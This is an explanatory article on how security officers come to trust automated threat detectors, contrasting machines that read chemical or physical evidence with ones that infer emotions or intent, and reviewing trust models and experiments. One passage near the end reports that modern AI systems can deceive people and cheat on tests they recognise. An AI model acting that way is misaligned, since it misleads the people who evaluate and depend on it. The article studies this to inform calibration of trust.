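# Physics-based and psychological trust in automated threat detection

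## Automated threat detection and what it means to trust a machine

Automated threat detection is the use of sensors and software to judge whether a person, an object or a place is dangerous. A security checkpoint might have two such machines. One samples the surface of a bag and reports traces of explosive. The other monitors the bag's owner by camera and reports signs of hostile intent. An officer then has to decide whether to search the bag, question the owner, call for help, or let him through. Either machine could be wrong, since a harmless residue can set off a trace detector, and a passenger who is afraid of flying can look a lot like one who is afraid of getting caught.

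The psychology of trust examines how far the officer believes each machine, and why. A group of researchers, chiefly Gerald Matthews, Jinchao Lin and April Rose Panganiban, has studied this for some years, mostly with soldiers and police in mind. In *Trust In Autonomous Systems For Threat Analysis*, Matthews, Panganiban and colleagues (2018) identified judging people as a particular challenge for future machines. They argued that trust could suffer because such systems are complex and unpredictable, act as members of a team, and can make operators doubt their own competence. The group has since proposed that people trust the checkpoint's trace detector as they would a good instrument, and the machine that infers intentions partly as they would a colleague.

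### What the machines look for

Most checkpoint equipment examines objects. *The Next 25 Years of Airport Security* (2026), a press release from the vendor Leidos, describes how airports went from X-ray machines and metal detectors to computed tomography (which builds a three-dimensional image of a bag), identity checks and screening by risk. Automated threat detection also has established military and police uses, according to Lin, Panganiban and colleagues (2022) in *Trust in the Danger Zone*, including detecting explosives, monitoring vehicles and people, and analysing social media profiles and financial transactions. Some of this software learns from examples to recognise suspicious objects or people in one setting.

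Airports still rely on staff watching screens to find threats in baggage images. In Gulf News' *Dubai Airports’ future could be 'Minority Report'-style AI that tracks passengers* (2026), Dubai Airports' chief executive, Paul Griffiths, proposed that AI should find them. Dubai already uses facial recognition at immigration, and nearly 800,000 passengers had cleared it that way by May 2026, but the system only establishes who someone is and does not judge whether they are dangerous.

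Video analysis is closer to a threat judgement. *Video in airport operations* is an advertisement of sorts, since Barzic is a sales manager for the camera maker Hanwha Vision, but it gives a fair idea of what the software flags: loitering, stopped vehicles, and people or vehicles in unexpected places or outside opening hours. To flag loitering, the software only has to measure how long someone stays in one spot, and the guard who gets the alert judges whether that is suspicious.

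Some of these sensors move around. The K5, a patrol robot made by the American company Knightscope, streams video from all sides, detects people and unusual heat, and carries a two-way intercom. Marcu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Would I Feel More Secure With a Robot?*, list car parks, airports, hospitals and hotels among the places where clients have put Knightscope's robots. They also recount how the New York Police Department cancelled its contract for Digidog, a robotic dog, after the public came to fear it as a surveillance drone on the ground. There, the distrust came from the people the robot watched. A police officer who works with a robot may fully trust it even if the neighbourhood hates it, and research on threat judgements is mostly about the officer's trust.

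Biometric Update's *SensAI Veritas expands security screening platform with real-time risk analysis* (2026) describes SensAI Gateway, a product for screening people at border control, prison visits and airport staff checks. The person answers questions from conversational software. SensAI Veritas's technology uses an ordinary camera to measure changes in blood flow and heart rate variability, which its algorithms interpret as possible signs of deception or concealed information. Rules set by the customer then determine whether the person goes on to routine clearance or is flagged for a closer look. Biometric Update notes that stress or mental effort can accompany the same changes, so the readings cannot establish deception by themselves. The article names no agency or airport that has bought the system, so it is evidence that the product is on sale but not that it is in use.

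SensAI Veritas insists that human operators make any decision that follows a flag, and Barzic likewise describes alerts that call for human input. Lin and colleagues similarly treat an advanced security robot as a decision aid that analyses a threat and may suggest what to do next. In their experiment, 118 students played soldiers who travelled a convoy route through a simulated town with a robot partner. At each stop, the robot sent a text message with its verdict, safe or threatening, and its reasons. Participants were instructed to look for danger themselves too, and warned that they might be confident in the robot's evaluation but not in its suggested action, or the other way round. The operator therefore has to judge at least whether the machine is right and whether to do what it recommends.

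### Trust, reliance and calibration

An officer can search a bag because the detector went off and still not trust the detector. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. Its widely used definition describes trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. If the officer could see every molecule on the bag, she would have no uncertainty and no need to trust the detector. If a mistake could do no harm, she would not be vulnerable, and her opinion of the detector would hardly matter. Trust also depends on the goal, because she might trust the same device to find explosives but not knives.

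Reliance is acting on what the machine reports. It often follows from trust, but it doesn't have to. If a standing order obliges the officer to search every bag that sets off the alarm, she will rely on the detector even if she thinks it is junk. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), writing about trust between people in organisations, made the same point about an employee who cooperates with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. People can also trust a machine without relying on it. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automatic system and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

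Some definitions place trust closer to action. Mayer and colleagues defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is an intention rather than an attitude. In the scheme that Lee and See borrowed from social psychology, beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Lin and colleagues measured both attitude and intention by asking participants how confident they were that the robot's assessment was correct and how likely they were to act on its recommendation. The two ratings responded similarly to the experiment's conditions, so the researchers averaged them for much of their analysis. Neither rating measures reliance, because participants never had to act on the robot's advice.

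Trustworthiness is whatever makes a machine or a person deserve trust. The officer can't observe it directly and has to judge it from the machine's record, its design or what others have told her, so a machine can deserve trust and not get it. Calibration is the match between how much someone trusts a machine and how well it performs.

Lee and See give examples of both over-trust, which exceeds what a system can do, and under-trust, which falls short of it and which they call distrust. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the over-trusting crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. When paper mills introduced automated controllers, some operators distrusted and rejected them, which undermined their potential benefits. The review also quotes an industrial operator who used to judge a boiler by its sound and the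 colour of its fire. He felt uncomfortable once computers had taken him away from those signs, understandably, because he had lost the evidence he knew how to read and had nothing as familiar to replace it.

An officer can make both mistakes on the same shift. She might wave through every bag that doesn't trigger the trace detector, including one that looks wrong to her, and ignore the machine that reads faces even when it has picked up something she missed. Lee and See therefore add functional specificity, the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function of a system rather than to the whole system. Suppose one robot does both jobs at the checkpoint. An officer whose trust has high functional specificity could believe its chemical readings and doubt its readings of people. With low specificity, she would have a single opinion of the robot, and a mistake in one job could make her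 lose confidence in its ability to do the other.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Certain characteristics could make the officer think that a machine or a colleague deserves her trust. Mayer and colleagues reviewed earlier lists of these characteristics, some with as many as ten, and reduced them to three.

Ability is the set of skills and competencies that lets someone have influence in a particular domain. An employer may trust a brilliant analyst with the analysis but not with the first call to an important customer, because she has no gift for dealing with people. Benevolence is the extent to which the trusted party seems to want to do good to the person who trusts them, apart from any selfish profit motive, as when a mentor helps a protégé without obligation or reward. Integrity is the perception that the trusted party keeps to a set of acceptable principles. Someone committed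 to profit at any cost does keep to a principle, but would be seen as having integrity only by a person who accepted that principle.

These are grounds for trust rather than trust itself. Being predictable is not enough to earn trust either. Mayer and colleagues describe a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news. His staff know he will do this, so they keep bad news to themselves. A trace detector that sounded its alarm for every bag would also be predictable, but it would be useless.

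All three grounds make sense for a human partner at the checkpoint. The officer wants her colleague to be good at spotting weapons, to back her up if a search leads to a confrontation, and to choose whom to search by rules she can accept. If a metal detector takes the colleague's place, she can sensibly ask whether it finds metal, but not whether it wishes her well, and it has no motive to lie to her. Lee and See attributed this problem to automation's lack of intentionality, meaning that it has no aims of its own, while qualities such as loyalty and benevolence reflect the aims of whoever has them. Yet these qualities are the most central to trust between people.

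Lee and See kept the other two grounds, matching integrity with a machine's process (whether its algorithms suit the situation) and benevolence with its purpose (what its designers built it to do). For a simple device, both grounds come close to the question of whether engineers designed it well for the job, which is nearly a question about ability again, and any good will belongs to the engineers. It therefore seemed reasonable to study trust in automation mainly as a judgement of competence. But Lee and See already saw that this might stop working as machines become more sophisticated and take on human features such as speech, because people may start to credit them with intentions and motives, whether or not the machines have any.

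### Tools and teammates

Whether someone does so depends on how they picture the machine. Psychologists call this picture a mental model, a simplified internal account of how a system works that a person uses to describe it, explain it and predict what it will do. A mental model can guide what a person pays attention to even if it is incomplete or wrong. Lin and colleagues give the example of a web-based service that recommends music. Its users held beliefs about the rules it used to pick songs, so their models were mechanical. Voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri express humanlike personality traits, which shape users' models of them.

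Matthews, Cumings and colleagues (2026), in *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?*, describe two mental models that people may apply to an intelligent machine. In the tool model, the user sees the machine as an advanced instrument, expects it to work when used properly, and does not mind if it lacks team spirit. In the teammate model, the user sees it as something like a human partner, with intentions and a capacity for social behaviour, and so may also care whether it is supportive and honest. The machine's appearance and speech can influence which model a person applies, as can the person's tendency to see human qualities in things. The model can also change with use. Matthews and colleagues suggest that a decision aid could begin as a tool and come to seem humanlike as it refers to a shared history in conversation, but that poor social skills could undo this effect.

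The content of a transparency message, in which a machine explains how it reached its judgement, may also matter. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, half of the participants got messages about physical evidence, such as chemicals, a metal object or a weapon-shaped X-ray image. The other half got messages about emotions and intentions, which the robot inferred from cues such as heavier breathing, the content of speech or body posture. Thermal readings could serve for both, since they might point to a fire in one message and, through the temperature of a face, to suspicious stress in another. The researchers assumed that the physical messages would encourage the tool model and the psychological ones a more humanlike model. This is plausible, but an officer could also regard a machine that reads faces or heartbeats as another measuring tool.

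Lee and See's standard definition of trust leaves room for either view because, as Matthews and colleagues point out in their 2026 review, its word "help" is ambiguous. A calculator helps an engineer to solve a problem, and so does an assistant who understands what the engineer is trying to achieve and adapts to it. The trace detector at the checkpoint surely helps in the way a calculator does. The machine that reports hostile intent is harder to place, so it is unclear whether the two machines call for the same kind of trust. Researchers have built a questionnaire, the Robot Threat Assessment (RoTA), to find out whether people's confidence in one sort of judgement is distinct from their confidence in the other.

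## What the machine analyses and what the person trusts in it

The RoTA is based on a distinction between two kinds of threat judgement. An analysis is physics-based if the robot only has to read a value from a meter or do some simple pattern recognition. A psychological analysis also requires the robot to infer something distinctly human about a person, such as an emotion, a motive, an attitude or an attempt to deceive. Psychological analysis still starts from a physical measurement, since no sensor measures fear directly. For example, a microphone picks up a voice, and the software then classifies it as anxious.

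Matching a fingerprint to a database counts as physics-based, even though a fingerprint is personal evidence, because the match only identifies whose finger it was and the software infers nothing about what that person wanted. The facial recognition at Dubai's immigration desks is physics-based for the same reason. So is the thermal camera in one of the RoTA's scenarios, which finds people inside a building by their heat. The name is imperfect, since the category also includes chemistry and database searches.

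A physics-based judgement can still matter because of what somebody might intend. Explosive residue on a bag is alarming because the owner might be planning an attack, but he might also work in a quarry. The trace detector cannot determine which is true, so the officer has to work it out herself or ask him.

### Hard cases

Whether an analysis is physics-based or psychological depends on what the machine reports, not on which sensor it uses. In Lin and colleagues' convoy experiment, a thermal sign of fire is a physics-based finding and a thermal sign of stress in a face is a psychological one, even if the same camera picks up both. If the camera reports only that a man's face is warmer than the faces around him, the report is physics-based, and an officer who concludes that he is nervous makes the psychological inference herself. A camera that screens passengers for fever would also be physics-based,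 because a fever is a state of the body.

Phishing filters are harder to classify, because a phishing email tries to trick its recipient into giving away something valuable, such as a password, and deception is on the list of psychological qualities. But Matthews and colleagues, in their 2026 review, use phishing as an example of a threat that an algorithm can assess by checking for well-defined cues, such as a missing signature block, grammatical errors or a spoofed sender address. No single cue proves fraud, but several together make it likely. Such a filter adds up features of the email and doesn't estimate what the sender wants, so it seems right to call it physics-based, although it involves hardly any physics. If the software instead reported that the sender was trying to frighten the recipient into paying, it would be making a psychological judgement about the same email.

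The review contrasts the phishing filter with a parole board that tries to imagine whether a prisoner, once released, will find a job and live with a supportive family or go back to the drug dealers he met in prison. This contrast between reasoning by formula and reasoning by story doesn't line up exactly with the contrast between matter and minds. The board might also consult a formula that estimates the risk of reoffending from age and gender. Such a formula predicts what a man will do without any claim about his state of mind, so by the definition it belongs with the fingerprint match. This uncomfortable result suggests that the two categories suit sensor readings better than forecasts.

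Eye tracking raises a further problem because it can be hard to tell whether the analysis is physics-based or psychological. Suppose a company tracks its employees' eye movements to catch insider threats, people who misuse access their employer gave them, for instance by stealing files. If the software flags a man because his gaze keeps returning to documents unrelated to his job, the analysis is physics-based because it records his behaviour. If it flags him because his eye movements suggest that he is hiding something, the analysis is psychological. But software that has learned from examples may report only that his eye movements resemble those of past offenders. Even its designers might not know whether it has detected a sign of guilt or a pattern caused by the screen layout.

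The most workable rule is to call an analysis psychological if the machine's verdict, or its stated reasons for the verdict, mention a state of mind. This rule suits research on trust because an officer can respond only to what she believes the machine is doing. In the convoy experiment, the robot gave both groups the same verdicts, and only its stated reasons differed.

### Matter or minds, competence or intentions

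An officer has performance trust in a machine if she trusts it because she thinks it is competent and reliable. She has relationship trust if she trusts it because of its perceived intentions, sincerity or conduct as a partner. Physics-based trust and psychological trust mean confidence in a physics-based or a psychological judgement, whatever the grounds for that confidence, so knowing what a machine analyses doesn't explain why she trusts it.

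Either kind of analysis can go with either ground for trust or distrust:

| | Competence (performance trust) | Intentions (relationship trust) |
|---|---|---|
| **Matter (physics-based analysis)** | An officer trusts a trace detector because it found every planted sample in last week's test. | An officer distrusts a chemical sensor because someone may have hacked it to pass dangerous bags. |
| **Minds (psychological analysis)** | An officer trusts an emotion classifier only for its results in tests on recorded faces. | An officer trusts a machine that reports hostile intent because it points out its own doubtful readings, which strikes her as honest. |

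A hacked sensor may detect chemicals as well as it ever did, but the officer distrusts the attacker who now controls what it reports. Although *Exploring the Safety, Trust, Psychosocial, Legal, and Economic Impact of Cyber Attacks* (Morgan, Herath and colleagues, 2026) deals with attacks on social robots, the same worry applies to a box that samples luggage. The intentions an officer distrusts can therefore belong to whoever controls the machine, including its maker or owner. This distrust makes sense whether or not a machine can have intentions of its own.

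The emotion classifier, software that assigns an emotion to a face or a voice, is the reverse case. An officer who trusts it only because of its test results treats it the same way she treats the trace detector. She may think it doesn't understand people at all.

Researchers often conflate the two distinctions. Matthews and colleagues pair trust in physics-based assessments with the tool model and trust in psychological assessments with the teammate model, as does the RoTA. According to the HRI Scale Database's *Robot Threat Assessment (RoTA) Scale* (2025), an expert review of the questionnaire, its makers wanted to measure an "individual's mental model of autonomous robot partners" and used the two kinds of judgement as elements. Yet the questions ask how far the robot is making a psychological judgement, how confident the respondent is in the analysis, and how likely the respondent is to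 act on the recommendation. None asks whether the robot seems honest or well-meaning, so someone who trusts an emotion classifier for its test results could give the same answers as someone who trusts it as a colleague.

The database's reviewers gave the scale 38% on their checklist. One of the marks it lost was for whether the final items capture the construct as the scale's authors defined it. The reviewers don't explain this deduction, but they also note that the authors never published the scenarios word for word, which may be why the scale lost the mark.

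### From judging minds to having intentions

The pairing could still be a fair approximation, if people usually ask about intentions when a machine assesses minds and seldom do when it assesses matter. The reasoning behind it has four steps:

1. A machine that judges minds invites people to see it as having one.
2. People who see it that way ask about its intentions as well as its competence.
3. Evidence of intentions differs from evidence of competence.
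4. So trust in psychological analysis can diverge from trust in physics-based analysis.

A person who notices that a passenger is frightened usually knows what fright is like, so it is natural to think that a machine that notices the same thing has some understanding of it. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, suggest that AI companions that recognise and express emotions may activate a mental model of sentience, the capacity to sense and feel.

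But a device can register signs of a mental state without seeming to have mental states itself. The polygraph has recorded suspects' pulse and sweat for about a century, and people who fear it don't usually think it has a mind. The companions that Pauketat and colleagues have in mind also express emotions, which a checkpoint camera doesn't. In their experiments, the researchers described an AI to participants as sentient, autonomous, both or neither. The results therefore show how people respond to a machine once they think of it as sentient, but they can't show that reading emotions is enough to make it seem sentient.

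Pauketat and colleagues describe an influential theory that people respond to computers in general with the same automatic social scripts they use with other people. If that is right, people might treat a talking trace detector the same way as a machine that reads faces, and what each machine analyses would make little difference to how they respond.

The convoy experiment only weakly supports the first step. Participants rated how far the robot was making psychological judgements. The average rating was 3.24 out of 5 for the psychological messages and 2.81 for the physical ones. Lin and colleagues used this rating to measure how active the humanlike model was. But a polygraph examiner could give a polygraph a 5 on that question without thinking of it as humanlike.

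The best defence of this step is that it claims only a tendency. Matthews and colleagues allow that a software developer might apply the tool model even to a highly personal conversation with an AI, while someone very prone to seeing human qualities in things might humanise an abstract technical disagreement. On this view, a machine that judges minds makes users more likely to apply the teammate model, but their disposition can outweigh that effect. This is plausible, but it leaves the argument dependent on an effect of unknown size.

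Even if the officer sees a mind in the machine, she might not care about its motives. Psychologists often separate experience, the capacity to feel, from agency, which includes the capacity to plan and to control oneself. Only something with agency can have intentions toward others. People credit babies with feelings, for example, but rarely wonder whether a baby has integrity. If a machine that reads emotions seemed to have experience but no agency, the officer would have no reason to question its intentions.

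In practice, people don't seem to separate sentience and autonomy so sharply. Pauketat and colleagues ran four experiments with 2,702 participants in total and found that describing an AI as sentient made it seem more autonomous. Describing it as autonomous had a smaller effect on how sentient it seemed. People who imagine that a machine feels therefore tend to imagine that it also governs itself, and it then becomes sensible to ask about its motives.

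Matthews and colleagues expect the difference to appear when something goes wrong. A user with the tool model should blame bad advice on poor design or use in the wrong setting, while a user with a humanlike model may suspect hostility. Their example is a disaffected delivery driver who believes an AI is prompting him to make a mistake so that the company has a pretext to fire him. But the driver's grievance is really against the company, and he could just as well suspect it of rigging a simple route planner. People may ask about intentions because they see a mind in the machine, but they can also do so when they see only a tool.

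The officer can judge a machine's competence from its results, such as how many planted weapons it finds and how often it raises a false alarm. Evidence of its intentions comes from how candid it is, whose interests it serves, and what it does when nobody is checking. One objection is that results are evidence of both. If the machine misled the officer, the falsehoods would eventually show up as errors, and if it unfairly singled out certain passengers, someone could count their false alarms. If its record were perfect, she would have little reason to question its intentions.

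Even so, the same error can have different causes. If a camera misses a knife because its lens is dirty, cleaning the lens fixes the problem. Cleaning won't help if an insider has set the camera to ignore certain travellers, but both cases count as one miss in the statistics. A good test record is also reassuring only if the machine behaves the same way outside the test. Matthews and colleagues mention that modern AI systems can deceive people to reach their goals, including by cheating on tests. If a system can recognise a test, a high score is weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use.

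The conclusion is almost too easy to accept, because trust in any two functions can differ, often for ordinary reasons. The officer may doubt a machine that reads faces simply because she thinks it makes more mistakes. Her psychological trust would then be lower than her physics-based trust, but performance trust would explain both levels of trust.

The argument needs a difference in what raises or lowers trust, because a difference in the amount of trust can't support it alone. Signs of bad faith, or a general dislike of humanlike robots, should reduce trust in a machine that reads faces more than trust in one that reads chemical traces, while a failed test should reduce trust in both. Experiments have found part of this pattern. There will also be exceptions. A rumour of hacking could quickly ruin trust in a trace detector. Pauketat and colleagues found that describing an AI as autonomous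 increased perceived threat more than describing it as sentient did, so a patrol robot that chooses its own route might worry people more than a fixed camera that reads faces, even if the robot only looks for fires.

### Similar pairs of terms

Other researchers have divided trust in ways that look similar. Their distinctions mostly concern what a person trusts in a machine, and are independent of what the machine analyses.

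Theresa Law and Matthias Scheutz distinguish performance-based from relation-based trust, and this distinction is the closest match to the columns of the table. According to Matthews and colleagues, performance-based trust depends on a robot's reliability, capability and competence, while relation-based trust depends on its social agency, especially whether it is sincere and ethical. They add that a user with the tool model has only performance-based trust, while a user with the teammate model has both kinds, because performance always matters at work. The hacked sensor is again hard to fit in, because it has no social agency. The officer's suspicion would have to count as doubt about the sensor's reliability, which leaves out the fact that somebody is trying to fool her.

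Malle and Ullman (2023), in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, describe developing a questionnaire for a similar pair, performance trust and moral trust. According to the HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024), they cut it from 62 items to 32, then to 16. Half of the 16 measure performance trust, with words such as "consistent", "skilled" and "meticulous", and half measure moral trust, with words such as "candid", "principled" and "genuine". *Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot* (2021) likens performance trust to people's trust in automation and moral trust to trust between humans, and examines which kind of violation hurts trust in a robot more. A robot that analyses chemicals could commit either violation, and so could one that analyses faces.

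Moral trust isn't quite the same as believing that a machine is on one's side. A scrupulous robot might report the officer for skipping a search. She could give it full marks on all eight moral items and still feel that it did not wish her well, and none of the 16 items would measure that feeling. A later version of the questionnaire adds benevolence. The item "someone you can count on" belongs to performance trust, though it describes a friend more naturally than a metal detector.

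Daniel McAllister's older distinction between cognition-based and affect-based trust comes from research on managers and their colleagues. Cognition-based trust rests on reasons, such as a colleague's record and competence, and affect-based trust rests on emotional ties and mutual care. McAllister's terms describe how a person comes to trust, while the table's columns, competence and intentions, describe what she trusts. Reasons and feelings can each affect trust in either column. If an officer learned that the maker of her detector also sold advice to smugglers, she would have good reason to distrust the maker's intentions, even if she felt no betrayal. She could also overrate an old detector's accuracy because she had grown fond of it.

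In *Mortal vs. Machine*, Prahl (2025) wanted to compare a robot with a human co-worker on identical terms, so he kept only qualities that both can show. One is ability, meaning perceived competence and reliability at the task, which matches performance trust. The other is value congruence, meaning that the machine weighs decisions and trade-offs as the person would. For example, the makers of a trace detector can make it very sensitive, so that it misses little but stops many innocent travellers, or less sensitive, so that the queue keeps moving. An officer who worries most about bombs might distrust the less sensitive detector, even though it works as its makers intended and nobody has hacked it.

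Her complaint is about priorities, and she can make it without imagining that the detector wants anything. For simple machines, value congruence therefore fits the intentions column better than good will does. It also helps a manager decide what to change, since a clash of priorities calls for a new setting, while poor performance may call for a new detector. It would fit the hacked sensor less well, because there the officer objects to being deceived.

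Prahl left benevolence out because current robots cannot show genuine good will and because existing questions about it make many respondents drop out. The first reason is weaker than it seems, because people may trust a machine for good will that it doesn't have. The dropout counts against the view that users readily wonder about a robot's motives, since fewer respondents should give up if questions about a robot's kindness made sense to them. However, Matthews and colleagues cite evidence that a chatbot with a warm, humanlike style seemed more benevolent than one with a technical style, so such questions may make more sense to people once a machine talks to them.

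## Trust in a machine's competence and how it forms

Performance trust develops from a user's prior opinion of a machine, its record in use, and the information it provides about how it reached its judgements. An officer who gets a new trace detector, for example, already has an opinion of it. Colleagues may have told her that the last model was hopeless, or she may think machines are better than people at this sort of job. After a month she will have seen it be right and wrong many times, and that record should count for more than her initial opinion.

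Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed 127 studies and described three layers of trust. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation in general. Zhang et al., who study trust in automated vehicles, report that culture, age and gender all influence it. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, so the officer might trust the detector more at the end of a long shift, when she trusts her own eyes less. Learned trust comes from experience with the machine.

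Some people start out with what *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* calls a "machine heuristic", a tendency to see automation as safer and more trustworthy than humans. Reputation can also make people trust a machine less. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) mentions military robots that were never unpacked, often because they had a bad reputation or looked too complicated. The SWORD robot was deployed to Iraq in 2007, but soldiers never used it in the field because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly.

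The soldiers' distrust may well have been sensible, but distrust like this is hard to correct. A machine's record can't improve if nobody uses it, whereas an officer who trusts a bad detector will see some of its failures.

### How much performance counts

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies to estimate the size of an effect. Hancock and colleagues combined 10 papers reporting correlations and 11 reporting experiments. They compared a robot's performance, such as its reliability and false alarm rate, with its other attributes, such as its personality and how human it looks. They also looked at characteristics of the person and the environment.

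*Evolving Trust in Robots* (2021) updated this analysis and confirmed that the robot, the person and the context all affect trust. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) gives correlations from the update. A correlation of 0 means no relationship with trust, and 1 means a perfect one.

| Influence on trust | 2011 analysis (Hancock and colleagues) | 2021 update (as Kalluri reports it) |
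|---|---|---|
| Robot's performance | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Robot's other attributes | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| The person | 0.09 | 0.27 for ability, 0.22 for other characteristics |
| The environment | 0.11 | 0.27 for the team, 0.17 for the task |

Kalluri gives two different totals for the studies behind the newer figures, 69 and 142, so the figures deserve some caution. Performance ranks first in both columns, but its lead over the robot's other attributes is much smaller in the update. The smaller lead may partly reflect how the researchers sorted the factors. As Kalluri describes it, the newer category of attributes includes transparency and predictability, which arguably concern competence as much as personality.

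The experiments in the 2011 analysis also suggest that a robot's attributes affect trust. When researchers varied a robot's performance, average trust differed between groups by 0.71 standard deviations, a fairly large effect but one based on only two studies. Varying its attributes made a difference of 0.47 across eight studies. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a meta-analysis of 65 articles, covers chatbots, automated vehicles and plain algorithms. Reliability predicted trust in these systems, and so did human likeness, which doesn't necessarily make a system better at its job.

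Hancock and colleagues excluded decision aids that weren't robots, so they would not have included a tabletop trace detector. Almost all the studies they found measured trust only once, after the person had finished interacting with the robot. A single measurement can show that people trust reliable robots more, but not how their trust changes after each success or failure.

### A model of learned trust

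Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a simple mathematical model of this process. They describe a person's trust at any moment, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a Beta distribution. This is a probability curve whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Roughly, α is the weight of the person's good experience with the machine and β the weight of the bad. The model's prediction is the average of the curve, α / (α + β). After each task, one of the numbers goes up:

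- If the machine succeeds, α increases by a fixed amount, wˢ.
- If the machine fails, β increases by another fixed amount, wᶠ.

Each person has their own starting values and weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the officer starts at α = 8 and β = 2, so her trust is 8/10, or 0.80. With her weights, each success adds 1 to α and each failure adds 3 to β. If the detector fails once, β rises to 5 and her trust falls to 8/13, or about 0.62. The detector then has to succeed 12 times in a row to bring her trust back to 20/25, or 0.80.

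With more experience, trust would drop less after a failure, but it would take just as many successes to recover. A colleague with α = 80 and β = 20 also starts at 0.80, and one failure lowers her trust only to about 0.78. She still needs 12 successes to return to 0.80, because α has to be four times β.

If the machine's reliability, r, stays constant, trust eventually settles at r·wˢ / (r·wˢ + (1 − r)·wᶠ). With the officer's weights, trust in a detector that is right 90% of the time settles at 0.75. The detector would have to be right about 92% of the time to keep her trust at 0.80. The lower figure may not be under-trust, because a trust rating isn't quite an estimate of how often the machine is right, and someone who stands to lose more from a failure than she gains from a success has reason to be wary. The starting values don't appear in the formula, so according to the model, the officer's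 first expectations fade with experience, but the weight she gives to failures always matters.

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from an earlier experiment. The 39 participants steered four simulated drones with a joystick and checked the drones' images for threats, but could see only one of the two displays at a time. An automatic detector with a reliability of 70%, 80% or 90% warned them of threats. They rated their trust after each of 100 trials. Guo and Yang gave the model each participant's first ten ratings and then one in every ten, and the model predicted trust with a typical error of 0.072. Two older models had errors of 0.101 and 0.139, but Guo and Yang had adapted them to use only the detector's record, without the behavioural data those models might otherwise have used.

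Most participants gave failures more weight than successes, but not everyone followed the model. Guo and Yang called those who followed it "Bayesian decision makers". The trust of the "oscillators" swung up and down, while the "disbelievers" had little trust throughout. Four people almost always reported very low trust, which the detector's performance hardly justified, since even its worst version was 70% reliable. Their disposition seems to have affected their trust more than anything they saw.

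Trust can grow overall even when failures carry more weight than successes. In Kalluri's computer simulation of human-robot teams, gains in trust outweighed losses in every scenario because the model allowed robots to repair trust through communication and transparency. A simulation only shows what follows from its own rules. Rezaei Khavas, Ahmadzadeh and Robinette (2020), in *Modeling Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, found that many trust models use performance as a main input, but most suit only one type of robot or task, which makes them hard to compare.

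Guo and Yang also assumed that the machine's ability never changes, but a real detector's ability can change when it gets dirty or its maker updates the software. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, the automation became more reliable for one group of participants and less reliable for another. Trust didn't differ between the groups or change over time. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* reports a later experiment that gave participants immediate feedback on their own performance. The automation's initial reliability affected their trust, but later changes in its reliability did not.

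Under the Beta model, trust should change slowly because old experience keeps its full weight, but a lasting change in reliability should still have some effect. These results suggest that people can form an impression of a machine early and then stop updating it. An airport that wants to know whether a detector has deteriorated should test it rather than rely on officers to notice.

### What explanations add

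Explanations can give the officer some evidence of competence before the machine has much of a record. Kalluri describes a common scheme with three levels of transparency: what the machine is doing, how it is reasoning, and what it predicts will happen. For a trace detector, this might mean showing that its sensor is working, which chemical it has found, and how likely a search is to find a bomb. If the officer learns that the chemical is a common fertiliser, she can ask the passenger whether he is a farmer. She can also catch mistakes that she would have missed with an alarm alone.

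But more explanation doesn't always increase trust. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* compared medium and high transparency in a more reliable and a less reliable system. Trust averaged 3.14 for the more reliable system and 2.30 for the less reliable one, regardless of transparency level. High transparency did help participants reach correct decisions about a quarter faster. This is arguably better than an increase in trust, because an explanation that made people trust good and bad systems equally would damage calibration. The comparison doesn't show how much medium transparency improves on no explanation.

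Whether the officer follows the machine's advice also depends on how much she trusts her own judgement. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* studied people who compared faces with help from a simulated recognition system that was 95% accurate. The more they trusted the system relative to themselves, the more its help improved their accuracy (correlation 0.32). But even those who trusted it were less accurate with its help than the system was alone, so they must sometimes have overruled it when it was right.

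### False alarms and misses

In Guo and Yang's model, every failure by the same machine has the same weight. But a threat detector can either raise a false alarm over a harmless bag or miss a dangerous one, and these errors should affect different behaviours. False alarms give the officer reason to ignore alarms, while misses give her reason to check bags that the detector has let through. Researchers call acting on an alarm "compliance". They use "reliance", in a narrower sense than usual, for carrying on as normal when there is no alarm.

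The effects are less separate in experiments. False alarms have often reduced both people's willingness to act on alarms and their willingness to depend on silence, while misses have reduced only the latter. In experiments with simulated baggage X-rays, false alarms led to worse performance and less use of the aid than misses did, even though the researchers had made both errors equally noticeable. This may be because a false alarm makes people doubt the whole machine, not just its alarms. In Lee and See's terms, their trust would have low functional specificity.

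False alarms don't always damage trust so much. In a simulated mine search where people had both a human and an automated adviser, the automation's false alarm rate did not affect their trust in it. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang followed 41 participants in a threat detection task and found that, as participants gained experience with an imperfect aid, they complied more with its alarms and relied more on its silence. People can apparently learn to tolerate errors, at least when they have a second task and need the help.

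Designers usually prefer a sensitive detector, since missing a bomb is much worse than searching a harmless bag. Where threats are rare, most alarms can be false even if the detector is very accurate. A screening officer's trust in the detector then depends heavily on what she counts as a success.

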